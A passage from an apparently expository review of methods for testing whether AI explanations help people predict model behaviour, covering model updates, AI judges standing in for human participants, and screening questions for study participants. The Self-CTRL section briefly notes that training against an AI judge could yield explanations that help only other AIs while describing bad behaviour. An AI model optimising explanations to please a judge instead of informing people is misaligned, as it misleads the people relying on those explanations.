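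The model now gets 10 more patients right, but the results are worse by 10 patients because the nurse is still guarding against the old mistakes. The same work presents a retraining method that makes updates more compatible with what users have learned. On three datasets, the method did this while keeping accuracy high.

It is harder to tell how well explanations still apply after an update, but an experiment by Mayne and colleagues offers indirect evidence. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacement explanations closed 28 to 33 percent of the gap, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the model's own. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific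 to one model. Two versions of the same model may be even more alike than models from different families.

That is only partly reassuring, because the experiment used only cases in which both models gave the same first answer, and users are most at risk where the versions disagree. A study of updates should run both versions several times on the same questions and sort the questions by whether the usual answer changed. Participants would learn how the old version behaves and then predict the new one's answers. Half could receive a note saying what had changed. On questions where the answer stayed the same, lower accuracy among those who read the note would suggest that it made them distrust knowledge that was still correct.

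### AI judges in place of participants

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have AI models make the predictions instead. *ConSim* defends this as a way to run large experiments cheaply and decide which human studies are worth paying for, but not as a replacement for human studies. Whether this approach works depends on how closely the AI models' predictions match people's.

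Early results were encouraging. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, human readers agreed with one another at 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. On a second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies, they agreed with one another at 0.27 and with GPT-4 at 0.30. Matching human agreement on the second task was a small achievement because people agreed so little with one another.

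Hong and Roth found much less agreement. Their AI judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60 percent of the time, when chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement. The judges also made explanations look far more helpful than they were for people, whose average accuracy rose by 2 points, compared with about 15 for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one.

Much of that difference may come from the scoring. Hong and Roth let the judges say that they couldn't guess and counted this as wrong, while people always had to choose. In one typical comparison, explanations raised the share of questions that the weaker judge was willing to answer from 44 to 77 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81 to 85 percent. Researchers comparing judges with people should give both the same options.

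A judge may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The other model classified half the test texts correctly, so a judge that always gave the true answer would score 50 percent. Judges given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 70 percent on several datasets, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40 percent of the other model's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

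Replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1" stops a judge from simply solving the task, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. When Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only revealed the name, such as "surgeon", it beat all the real explanations of the same kind. They recommend including this sort of empty explanation as a check, using several judges, and choosing more cases in which the model is wrong.

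Judges might rank explanations correctly even if the scores they give are wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this with 14 AI models and versions of five earlier human studies. The paper compares this to two badly calibrated thermometers that can agree on which room is warmer. A judge will rank two explanations correctly if its errors for them differ by less than their true effects do. In one of the human studies, people scored 63.6 percent after one type of explanation and 61.4 percent after another. A judge that scored the first type correctly but overrated the second by 3 points would reverse the order.

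In another of the studies, which compared three explanations for healthcare professionals, the rankings from 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking. A random ranking would do so half the time, because three explanations can come in only six orders and three of those correlate positively. Kenny and colleagues could rule out a correlation of zero or below for only five models. Transfer studies often compare explanations that differ by a few points, where judges are least reliable. Judges may also find differences that don't exist for people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of effects that were not significant with human participants.

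An AI judge also has the diabetes explanation in front of it throughout, so it can't show what a nurse would forget within an hour. These studies also don't show that it would distort an explanation to fit earlier beliefs, as the property experts did. Judges are more useful for preparing a study, such as finding follow-up questions that are ambiguous or that anyone could answer without the explanation.

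An AI judge's agreement with people will matter more if developers use such judges in training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for explanations that help an outside judge, human or automatic, predict the model's behaviour. If the judge is an AI that reads explanations differently from people, this training could produce explanations that help only other AIs. An explanation can also score well even if the behaviour it describes is bad. For example, a model might truthfully report that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb".

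### Screening people when an explanation can be read in several ways

A question about a table of factors has one right answer, but a question about an explanation in ordinary language often doesn't. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Chen and colleagues found that readers disagreed about whether this helped them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did because it showed that the model compares lifespans, while others thought it didn't because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

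A screening question can still test whether people follow the explanation instead of their own opinion, and whether they notice when the explanation doesn't imply an answer. Chen and colleagues used an 11-question exam with a pass mark of nine. If each question offered "yes", "no" and "can't tell", someone answering at random would pass about once in 729 attempts.

The sample item below is for the nurse's language model. Participants read two pieces of advice and their explanations:

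- A: The model recommended a heart check for a 64-year-old with chest pain, because "anyone over 60 with chest pain needs one".
- B: The model advised against a heart check for a 35-year-old, because "heart disease does not affect people under 40".

For each new patient, they judge whether the explanation implies that the model will recommend a check, that it won't, or neither.

| Explanation | New patient | Right answer | Mistake it can catch |
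|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aged 70, chest pain | Will recommend | Not applying a stated rule to a new case |
| A | Aged 70, no chest pain | Not settled | Reading "anyone with chest pain" as "only people with chest pain" |
| A | Aged 45, chest pain | Not settled | Answering from medical knowledge |
| B | Aged 38, chest pain | Won't recommend | Correcting the model instead of predicting it |

The last row needs a clear instruction, because a good nurse will want to object. Hong and Roth told their volunteers to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was unreasonable. Researchers should also try each question on a few people first and drop any that careful readers disagree on, such as the one about turtles.

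Answers to the screening questions must be scored against what the explanation implies, not what the model goes on to do. In the Casablanca example, a careful reader would predict yes, but the model said no. Scoring the screen against the model's answers would exclude that reader and admit someone who had misread the explanation or guessed. The main test is scored against the model's real answers because it measures whether people can predict them.

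The sample item includes only heart-check cases. A question about what explanation A implies for diabetes would test overgeneralization, so it belongs in the main test, not the screen.
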